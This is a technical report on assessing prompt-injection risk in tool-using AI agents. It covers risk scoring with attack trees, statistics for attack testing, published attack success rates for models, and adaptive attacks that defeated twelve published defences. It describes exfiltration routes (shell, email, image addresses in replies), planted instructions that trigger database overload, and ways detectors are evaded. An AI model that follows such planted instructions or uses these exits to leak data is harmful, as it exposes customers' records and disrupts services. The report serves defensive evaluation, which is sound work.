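| Tools shown to the agent | Visible risky tools | Severity-weighted sum | Successful attacks |
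|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| Next tool the task needs | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Next tool needed, if authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

Attacks never succeeded more often against a method that left fewer tools visible, so the count ranked the methods reasonably well. However, the size of a reduction was a poor predictor of how many attacks it stopped. Keyword matching removed 90% of the visible risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool each attacker wanted was still visible. The last two methods had almost the same count, but attacks succeeded a quarter of the time against one and never against the other.

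The simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible, so some link between visibility and attack success was guaranteed. Seven real models matched the simulated agent on the last two methods. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test forced models to choose a tool where possible and these methods show very few. A variant with an even lower count, 0.15, also stopped every attack, but it failed half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

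The nearest evidence on distance comes from *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), which planted an instruction in the result of an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call, with 20 trials for each position. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 60% of trials at the first call, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and none after that. These results don't show that distance protects a system, because the study varied when the agent read the text, not how many components separated the text from a privileged action. The agent's usual sequence also had only three calls, so the agent may have finished before it reached the later instructions.

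Muruaga's tests check the permission software more than the blast radius. All 99 simulated chains of agents behaved as the rules predicted, which suggests that the program applies the rules correctly but not that the radius predicts harm. Counting controls may also reveal little about how well they protect a system. With rules forbidding all eight combinations, none of 544 data theft attacks succeeded on the InjecAgent benchmark. After Muruaga removed one of those rules, 39.9% succeeded.

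A company can check its own figures against attack tests. *Data Agents Under Attack* measures blast radius as the broadest effect observed in each test's log. The measured blast radius may be smaller than the one computed from the design, because an attacker might not find everything within reach. If it is larger, for example because the redesigned assistant reveals a second customer's record, the inventory is missing a path or a read restriction doesn't work.

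## Scoring attack paths before and after a control

Van hamme and colleagues developed MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) to help a company judge which attack it should worry about most and whether a new control would stop it. A count of tools or source-action pairs doesn't show either. An analyst starts with a harm the company fears, such as the theft of customer records, works back to the ways an attacker could cause it and scores the risk. The analyst then scores the risk again with the control in place and compares the two scores.

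### From a diagram to a score

The procedure adapts a risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards institute, and has four stages.

1. The analyst draws a data flow diagram, which shows the system's programs, data stores and outside parties, the data that passes between them, and the trust boundaries that the data crosses. From this the analyst lists the assets to protect, such as databases and credentials.
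2. The analyst chooses threat sources, leaving out anyone who lacks a motive or a way in. People who know the business then rate the harm if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low impact means a quick recovery, and high impact means major disruption or losses. The serious cases become impact scenarios.
3. For each scenario, the analyst draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the steps that lead to it. The harm is at the top. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve, then techniques for achieving each objective, and finally vectors, which are concrete routes through this particular system. Indirect prompt injection is a technique, and an instruction hidden in a support email is a vector.
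4. The analyst rates the likelihood of each vector and combines the ratings into a risk score.

A vector's likelihood depends on two ratings, capability fit and residual success likelihood. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. It is high if the attacker has enough skill, moderate if the attacker is one level short, and low if the attacker is two levels short. Residual success likelihood is the analyst's estimate of how likely the vector is to work despite the existing controls.

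| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Accidents have no attacker, so the analyst rates how likely the model is to make the error by itself. The vector's likelihood can't exceed that rating.

The analyst then combines the vectors:

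scenario likelihood = min over objectives of (max over the vectors for that objective)

The attacker needs only one vector for each objective and will choose the easiest, so the rule takes the highest likelihood among that objective's vectors. But the attacker has to achieve every objective, so the hardest one limits the attack, and the rule takes the lowest of the objectives' likelihoods.

Finally, the analyst multiplies likelihood by impact, counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. The possible scores are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9.

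### Customer data theft through OpenClaw

Van hamme and colleagues apply MATRA to a solo developer who runs an online booking service with help from OpenClaw. The agent answers support email, takes instructions through Telegram and can run shell commands, including queries on the live customer database. The researchers list seven assets and nine impact scenarios, eight of them high-impact.

In the data theft scenario, a malicious customer has to both manipulate the model and get the data out. The likelihood of manipulating the model stays high throughout. The table shows the residual success likelihood of four exits as the developer adds controls one at a time. The scores for no controls, the container and all three controls are published. The score for the container with only the allow-list follows from the rule.

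| Exit | No controls | Container without network access | Container and recipient allow-list | Container, allow-list and output sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low | Low |
| Image address in a Telegram reply | High | High | High | Low |
| Link in a Telegram reply | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Risk score | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

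With no controls, both objectives have a high likelihood, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9. The container closes the shell exit, but the attacker can switch to email, so the highest likelihood among the exits stays the same. The allow-list closes email, but the image address remains. The objective's likelihood drops to low only when sanitisation removes data-carrying addresses from replies, which reduces the score to 1 × 3 = 3.

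The order of the controls makes no difference. If the developer added the allow-list and sanitisation but not the container, the shell would still be open and the score would stay at 9. As with privilege-escalation distance, a single open route determines the result. A developer who looked only at this score would see no benefit from installing any one control alone, even though all three are needed to lower it.

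Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend a second view, the full attack surface, which includes every feasible vector. A simple version counts the exits that still have more than a low chance of success. That count falls from 4 to 3 with the container, to 2 with the allow-list and to 0 with sanitisation, so it reflects the exits each control closes.

The wider view also helps because the combining rule can underestimate risk. If three independent exits each work half the time, an attacker who tries all three has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of success, but the rule gives 50%. The rule can also overestimate risk. If two objectives are independent and each has a 50% chance, the attacker achieves both only 25% of the time, but the rule again gives 50%.

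### Database disruption and record corruption

The other two worked scenarios involve the same database, which also serves the booking website and its payments.

In the disruption scenario, a competitor plants an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 10,000 bookings, the query produces 100 million rows and uses so much of the database's capacity that the booking service stops working. Van hamme and colleagues propose a time limit for each query, a cost estimate before it runs and a cap on simultaneous connections. These controls reduce the likelihood of excessive resource use from high to low, which lowers the score from 9 to 3.

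The corruption scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a command that leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. The likelihood of such an error is moderate, so the score is 2 × 3 = 6. A read-only database account lowers the likelihood of the command changing any data from moderate to low, which reduces the score to 3, but it would also prevent the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings. The researchers also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it, which would still let the agent cancel them.

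The container helps with neither scenario, because the agent needs database access to do its job. MATRA is useful here because it ties each control to the objective it affects. The query limits would not lower a pair count, since planted text could still trigger a database query.

### The support assistant's scores

The same procedure works for the invented support assistant. In this scenario, Dana, the malicious customer, steals other customers' records, and the impact is high.

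| Measure | Original | Redesigned | With limits on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-action pairs | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Risk score for data theft | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The redesign leaves the score at 9 because the assistant can still email Dana. To account for the limits on reading, an analyst can add "read other customers' records" to the tree as a third objective, and its low likelihood reduces the score to 3. The risk score is a better guide than the pair count here, but it covers only one scenario and does not reflect the removal of the shell, which could have done many other kinds of damage.

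Dana's attack also casts doubt on the published score of 3 for OpenClaw. If the allow-list contains the malicious customer's address, email remains an open exit and the score stays at 9. The score falls to 3 only if the list excludes the attacker or something else limits what the replies can contain.

### Weaknesses in the scores

Small changes in the analyst's judgment can change the score. The malicious customer needs little technical skill to plant the instructions. If the exits also require little skill, the customer's capability fit is high, and in the first table high fit and low residual success result in a moderate likelihood. The three controls would then reduce the score from 9 to 6 instead of 3. The published score of 3 depends on the analyst's judgment that every exit takes at least moderate skill.

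Impact ratings matter just as much. The case study rates accidental damage to the database's records as moderate. But MATRA gives each scenario the highest impact rating from any threat source, and here that rating comes from deliberate attacks. If the accident kept its own rating, the read-only account would lower the score from 4 to 2.

A high-impact scenario can't score below 1 × 3 = 3, so it gets the same score whether a control makes the attack unlikely or nearly impossible. Lowering the score further requires reducing the impact, for example by limiting how many records the agent can reach. The numbers only put the grades in order, so a drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that the company has removed two thirds of the risk.

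Some of the case's assumptions are out of date or doubtful. The researchers describe OpenClaw as having no sandbox by default, but according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), versions from the end of March 2026 onwards use one automatically if the computer has the software to run it. The link exit is rated only moderate because the user has to click, but PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes default link previews that make the click unnecessary. One OpenClaw setting turns these previews off. Neither correction changes the published 9, since other exits were already open, but a developer who blocked images and left previews on would underestimate the remaining risk.

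Van hamme and colleagues ran no attacks to check their ratings. The nearest check is *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), which tried 169 planted attacks on a real OpenClaw installation with working email, chat and web access. Between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model, and attacks through group chats succeeded with all five models. An attack counted as a success only if it reached its final goal, so the planted text must have influenced the agent at least that often. MATRA's grades don't correspond to percentages, so whether these results justify a "high" rating for injection is a matter of opinion. That rating seems reasonable for a support address, where a customer whose first attack fails can send another email.

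The MATRA paper acknowledges most of these limits. It argues that coarse grades restrict the effect of subjective judgment and that anyone can audit the rating at each point in the tree. It suggests using attack tests or operating records to improve the ratings. An analyst may miss an attack that no catalogue lists, but once someone discovers the technique, the tree shows which objectives and scenarios it affects. The paper concedes that the combining rule may underestimate the risk from several moderate paths, and says that the full attack surface view partly makes up for this. It tests MATRA only on a single agent, and systems in which agents pass messages to each other may need a larger model.

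### Other scoring schemes

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) also uses attack trees, for a healthcare system whose attackers aim to interfere with treatment, leak patient records or disrupt access. It rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and bases likelihood on the most plausible path, as MATRA does within an objective. The longer scale detects smaller improvements but requires finer judgments.

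*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) replaces some of that judgment with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0–10 severity scale for software flaws. The paper uses published vulnerabilities to score how easily an attacker could exploit each step, and adds impact only at the attacker's final goal. If no published flaw matches a new attack on a language model, the analyst picks a similar one, so scores for the attacks that are hardest to rate still depend on judgment.

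The security non-profit OWASP has a scheme called AIVSS, whose version 0.8 also builds on CVSS. The assessor gives a flaw a CVSS score, then rates ten properties of the agent, such as autonomy, tool access and memory, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The formula is

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of the ten ratings. T depends on whether attackers already use the exploit and defaults to 0.97. M is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

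In one of OWASP's examples, an employee poisons the document store of a public relations agent. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and F is 7.5. The agent's properties add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 3.06, which raises the score to 8.9. Strong mitigations would reduce it to 5.9.

No mitigation can lower an AIVSS score by more than about a third, since M never goes below 0.67. OWASP chose this limit because agents behave unpredictably even with tested controls, and calls the value provisional. Restricting the agent can also have little effect on the score if the flaw is already severe. OWASP's example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an F of 9, for a total of 9.9. Lowering the rating for tools from 1 to 0 still gives 9.9 after rounding. To reduce the total, the assessor also has to lower the CVSS score, on the grounds that an attacker can do less without the tools. OWASP advises users to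 compare severity bands, such as "medium" and "high", instead of decimals, and not to average scores.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) derives scores from 0 to 1 by attacking the agent and grading the results, often with a language model as judge. The judge's scores were within 0.5 of human graders' scores 98% of the time. Because 0.5 is half the scale, small differences between two such scores mean little.

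### Whether raters agree

No published test appears to show whether two analysts using MATRA would draw the same tree or give the same ratings. The best evidence on agreement comes from AIVSS. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's protocol for payments by AI agents and asked eight people to each rate 15 of 25 threats to it. The researchers calculated the scores from these ratings, and the resulting severity band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

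That is encouraging, but the test made agreement easier than it would be in practice. The raters received finished threat descriptions and two practice examples, and didn't have to find the attack paths themselves. The bands are wide, and only 8 of the 48 threats in the full study reached "high". Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98).

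Agreement between raters also doesn't show that the formula is right. Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of AIVSS, which averages the CVSS score with the sum of the agent's properties. Their example of a poisoned context has a CVSS score of 8.3 and a sum of 6.5, which gives 7.2, or "high". The same two numbers in the version 0.8 formula give 9.4, or "critical". *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four older schemes for ordinary software on the same vulnerabilities and found little or no agreement. A company therefore has to use the same scheme and version before and after a change.

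Judging how well a control works seems harder than placing a threat in a band. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. In MATRA, a difference of one level can turn a 3 into a 6. The assessors disagreed mostly about controls that were documented but not clearly enforced in the software. An analyst who lowers a rating because of a control should therefore record the setting, code or test that shows the control is switched on.

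## Testing with attacks and how many tests are enough

An attack test gives a running system hostile content and records what the system does. It can therefore show whether a documented control works in the software, a question on which the assessors of control strength disagreed.

Testing also measures how often attacks succeed, which a structural count can't. Anyone can count the redesigned support assistant's 3 source-action pairs from its design, and the number is the same whichever model runs it. But how often a customer's planted text makes the assistant reveal someone else's address depends on the model, the wording of the attack and the number of attempts, so someone has to test it. A test covers only the attacks the testers thought of, so it can miss connections that a count would include. If every attack fails, the system may be safe, or the attacks may have been too weak.

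### Calculating three rates from a log

Dehghantanha defines three rates that software can calculate from a record of the agent's actions:

unsafe action rate = scenarios with at least one action that breaks policy ÷ all scenarios

policy adherence rate = actions that comply with policy ÷ all actions

out-of-role action rate = actions outside the agent's contract ÷ all actions

The contract lists the tools the agent may use in its role and the values it may pass to them. Suppose the support assistant's contract covers reading the open ticket, searching documents, looking up orders by number and replying to the customer who opened the ticket. Company policy forbids running code and opening or disclosing another customer's records. A small test of the original assistant might produce this log:

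| Scenario | What the assistant did | Actions | Against policy | Outside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a late order | Read the ticket, looked up the order, replied | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack: hidden text requests another customer's order | Read the ticket, looked up that order, sent the details | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack: an uploaded file requests a shell command | Read the ticket, searched documents, ran the command | 3 | 1 | 1 |
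| Attack: hidden text requests the customer list | Read the ticket, looked up the right order, replied normally | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about a storm delay | Looked up the order, opened a weather page, replied | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 15 | 3 | 2 |

The unsafe action rate is 2/5 = 40%, the policy adherence rate is 12/15 = 80% and the out-of-role action rate is 2/15 ≈ 13%.

The theft of the other customer's order doesn't affect the out-of-role rate, because the assistant used only permitted tools. Opening the weather page raises that rate without breaking any policy. Such a rise may mean that the contract is too narrow or that the agent has started doing things nobody planned for.

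All three rates depend on the mix of scenarios and actions in the test. Adding five more ordinary questions that the assistant handles correctly would halve the unsafe action rate to 20%. If the assistant had made 85 extra harmless lookups in the same five scenarios, policy adherence would rise to 97/100 = 97%, although the attacker would have stolen just as much. A company should therefore report hostile and ordinary scenarios separately and keep the mix fixed.

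The attack success rate in this log is 2 out of 3. If the assistant had opened the other customer's order but not sent the details, the attacker would have received nothing and the attack success rate would have fallen to 1 out of 3. The unsafe action rate would have stayed at 40%, which is a useful warning because a slightly better attack might get the details out. Dehghantanha likewise recommends treating partial outcomes as system failures.

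Researchers who use agents for security work face a similar problem. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that an agent's final success doesn't show whether it stayed within its scope and permissions. The review also found that the papers' test methods were often too different to compare.

An attack that only increases the company's bill may leave all three rates unchanged. Dehghantanha measures this risk separately, as the expected cost over a fixed period of the actions an agent takes while an attacker manipulates it.

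### A fair before-and-after test

To find out whether the redesign made the support assistant harder to attack, the company should run the same employee tasks on both versions, with the same model and settings. The attackers should get the same number of attempts, the same amount of time and the same kind of feedback. Otherwise, the attack success rate could fall because the tasks were easier or the attackers had less chance to improve their attacks.

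The attacks should change when the assistant does. A test set written for the original assistant might contain many attempts to send out the customer list with a shell command. These all fail against the redesigned version, but only because it has no shell. A real attacker would study the new version and ask it to include other customers' data in its reply. The testers should therefore receive a description of the new controls and spend their full budget looking for ways around them.

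The testers also have to restore the mailbox, database and memory after every trial, because an instruction left in memory by one attack could make the next one succeed. They should repeat each case several times, since results vary between runs.

Wherever possible, fixed code should determine whether an attack succeeded, using the tool log, changes to stored data and records of network traffic. The network records are essential for the original assistant because the tool log looks normal even when an employee's screen loads an outside image and data leaves in the image's address. The test must include the screen that displays replies, or it will not trigger this leak. If some judgments need a language model, Dehghantanha advises using one independent of the system under test and having people check a sample of 10% to 20% of the automatic labels.

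Finally, the company has to report how many ordinary tasks each version completed, because versions with similar safety scores can differ in how often they respond. In a test by the security vendor Reco, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Opus usually explained which instruction looked suspicious and declined to follow it. The test cases were hostile, so the figures don't show how often Fable 5 would fail an ordinary customer. But an empty response might be enough for an attacker who wants to disrupt a support desk, and it doesn't tell the employee who receives it that there was an attack.

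### What a test without successful attacks can prove

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, this gives 0.99%. A company that has seen 300 attacks fail in a row can't rule out an attack success rate of nearly 1%, because a system with that rate would pass the same test about one time in 20.

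| Trials, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% chance is not small when an attacker can keep sending emails. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

and over 300 attempts it is 95%. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the company would need a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt. Showing this would take roughly 30,000 trials without a single success.

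### How many trials a comparison needs

Comparing two versions takes more trials than most people expect. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, the number of trials for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means that two equally safe versions would appear different in only 5% of such tests. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 5% and 2%, the calculation is

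7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 585

| True rates | Trials for each version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 195 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 5% and 2% | about 585 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,315 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,740 |

Dehghantanha gives 100 trials per type of attack as an example of a fixed budget. With 100 trials for each version, the chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 5% to 2% is only about 21%. A company that tests this way will usually find "no significant difference" even when its control has stopped more than half of the successful attacks. Running the same cases on both versions and comparing the results in pairs can reduce the number of trials needed, depending on how often the two versions give the same result.

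Published rankings have the same problem. LivePI, the benchmark that planted 169 attacks on a working OpenClaw installation, gives these rates according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*:

| Model | Attack success rate | Approximate number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 46 |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 47 |
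| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 50 |

The last three models differ by at most four attacks, so their order is weak evidence of which is more susceptible. If Opus and Kimi were equally susceptible, a gap at least as large as theirs would still appear about 11% of the time, treating the two sets of trials as separate samples. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between Opus and Gemini.

A small test can be convincing if the result is extreme. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* shows that all 15 group chat attacks succeeded against each of the five models. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, the 95% lower bound on the attack success rate is 82% for each model. That is enough evidence for a company to keep strangers out of any group chat its agent reads, without running hundreds more trials.

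The number of trials also matters less when ordinary code is supposed to make an attacker's goal impossible. If the program around the support assistant adds the open ticket's customer number to every database query, the success rate for stealing another customer's record should be zero. A single success would prove that the code has a bug or that the designers overlooked a path. Evidence that the limit holds comes mainly from reviewing the code, while testers look for unusual cases that the reviewers missed.

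### Published rates for current models

A published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. The table gives results from 2026 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The Opus figures come from VentureBeat's account of the system card.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
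| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Gray Swan's benchmark of recorded attacks | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, adaptive attacker, detectors off | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios |
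| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, adaptive attacker, detectors on | 200 | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gray Swan's benchmark of recorded attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The success of attacks on Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment without any safeguards, all 200 attempts failed, but attacks through a graphical interface often worked. The coding result is therefore the wrong figure for assessing an agent that clicks through web pages.

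The attacker matters just as much. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's June system card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario in both tests. Three months later, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 9.26% of attempts, although Anthropic calls that model its most robust so far on the outside benchmark of indirect injection. The attacker may have improved between the two reports, so the coding figures can't show whether the newer model is easier to fool than Fable 5. Only testing both models against the same attacker could show that.

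OpenAI's results also differ by attack route. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 family, withstood 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, which gives failure rates of about 0.01% and 2.87%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, which resisted attacks in chat better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. The indirect figure is the relevant one for a support desk that reads customers' email.

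Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's new system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The results in the table are for the previous versions and shouldn't be assumed to hold for the new ones.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts predicts the results in the table badly. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts on Opus 4.6 would succeed at least once 79% of the time, but the attacker needed 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. For Fable 5.1, at 9.26% per attempt, the formula predicts that 200 attempts would breach practically all of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker breached 31. With detectors on, at 2.05% per attempt, it predicts about 39 breached scenarios, but the attacker breached 18.

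The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts per scenario would breach only about 43% of scenarios, compared with 63% if the rate were 1% in every scenario. No number of attempts could breach more than half. Reporting how many scenarios attackers breached after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and which ones, is therefore more useful to a company than reporting a single average.

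Repeated attempts on one scenario also add less evidence than attempts on new ones. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on Claude Code's Auto mode covered 72 scenarios. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be 4.1%. The appropriate bound probably lies between the two.

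Dehghantanha recommends calculating confidence intervals by bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the test results and measures how much the attack success rate varies among them. To account for repeated attempts at the same scenario, the company should draw whole scenarios rather than single attempts. The method doesn't give a useful interval when every attack failed, because every sample then has a success rate of zero.

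Conversely, a test can make the system look safer than it is if attackers adapt. Adaptive attackers use each failure to choose the next attempt, so their chance of success can rise as they go. Suppose 300 attempts with one kind of wording all fail, but the assistant's replies reveal which check is blocking them. The attacker then finds a wording that succeeds half the time. The 1% upper bound was correct for the original wording but doesn't apply to the new one, and running more trials with the original wording wouldn't change that.

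### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The best-known evidence of this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences are mainly meant to prevent or detect prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content.

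The original evaluations mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used a program that repeatedly proposes attacks, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better attacks. One version calculates improvements from the model's internal values, another trains a language model to write attacks, and a third keeps the most promising texts and varies them. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

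| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions, markers or reminders to the context | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI | Above 90% |
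| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often than adaptive ones. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark before the adaptive search reached 96%.

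The defence MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results from the first run. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to planted text. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of MELON and in 95% with one. Secrecy therefore prevented relatively few attacks, and a company can't count on maintaining it.

On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers together succeeded in every case. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because a case counted as broken if any one of many people broke it. Even so, a company shouldn't take resistance to an automated attacker as proof of safety.

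These tests favoured the attackers. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they allowed a lot of computing power. Some attacks also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a customer emailing a support desk wouldn't see. The percentages describe attacks after this optimisation, not the chance that a first attempt will work. They also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. However, the human participants succeeded against every defence they were given, with only limited information and feedback.

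The researchers conclude that a test cannot prove that a defence is secure, so testers should try as hard as possible to break it. They recommend giving human testers the details of every defence. They also warn against relying on a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

Nasr and colleagues add that developers shouldn't treat an automated attacker as a target to train against. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against such an attacker, so its high score in OpenAI's internal tests may partly reflect familiarity with that style of attack. The outside benchmark is therefore a better guide to how Astra handles attacks from other people. Nasr and colleagues note that training can produce real robustness if the attacks keep adapting during the training, but mainly against the kinds of attack it includes.

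All 12 defences depend on a model resisting or detecting hostile text, whether a user typed it or an outsider planted it. None removes a tool, narrows an account's permissions or blocks an outgoing connection, so the study doesn't show that attackers can get past those limits 90% of the time. Such limits still need adaptive testing because their code can contain mistakes. EchoLeak succeeded because its discoverers looked for a link format that Microsoft's filter missed and an approved domain that would forward data. Testing with a fixed list of ordinary image links would not have revealed either weakness.

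### Separating a model upgrade from a redesign

Companies often change the model and the software around it in the same release. If the attack success rate then falls, they can find out which change was responsible by testing all four combinations of the old and new model with the old and new software. The results below are invented, with 600 trials for each combination and attacks adapted to each one.

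| | Original assistant (20 pairs) | Redesigned assistant (3 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 5% |
| New model | 5% | 2% |

The table shows that the new model alone would have halved the rate. That halving is a reduction in susceptibility, because the original assistant with the new model still has all 20 pairs and can open all 40,000 customers' records. A company that compared only the old release with the new one would see the rate drop from 10% to 2% and might credit the redesign with the whole drop.

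GPT-6 Astra's improvement over its predecessor on Gray Swan's benchmark is of this kind. Putting Astra into the original assistant would probably stop many attacks, at least until someone found a more effective attack.

Such a discovery could also raise the redesigned assistant's rate, since customers' email still reaches the model. However, no wording could make that assistant run a shell command or change a refund, because it has no tool for either. The company should therefore report a separate success rate for each goal an attacker might have. A single average would count a shell command run by the original assistant the same as a misleading reply from the redesigned one.

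## Auditing whether the reduction holds in production

The redesigned support assistant has 3 source-action pairs at release, but it may have more six months later. An administrator could restore the shell during an outage and forget to remove it, or someone in marketing could connect an unapproved agent to the same mailbox. Tests from before the release can't reveal either change, so the company has to audit the system that employees use.

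The order of the audit matters, because an auditor can't check the permissions of an agent that nobody has listed.

| Step | Evidence | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List agents, tools and connectors | The company's register, compared with account, billing and network records | Which agents left a trace in those records |
| 2. Compare permissions granted with permissions used | Permission lists and access logs | Which rights an agent held but did not use in that period |
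| 3. Compare the configuration with the approved design | Exported settings, file fingerprints and change history | Whether the two matched on the day of the check |
| 4. Try the closed exits | Records from a server and mailbox that the auditor controls | Whether those particular routes are closed |
| 5. Replay attack tests | Tool logs, network records and changes to stored data | Whether known attacks work more often than before |
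| 6. Run containment drills | Times at which an incident began and ended | How quickly the company stops that kind of incident |

### Finding every agent

In May, CISA announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries. It recommends that companies keep a register that ties each agent's identity to an approved role, regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it.

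An auditor can look for missing agents in the list of apps with access to employees' mailboxes, in bills from model suppliers and in network traffic to those suppliers. An agent that an employee pays for privately and runs on a home computer might appear in none of these.

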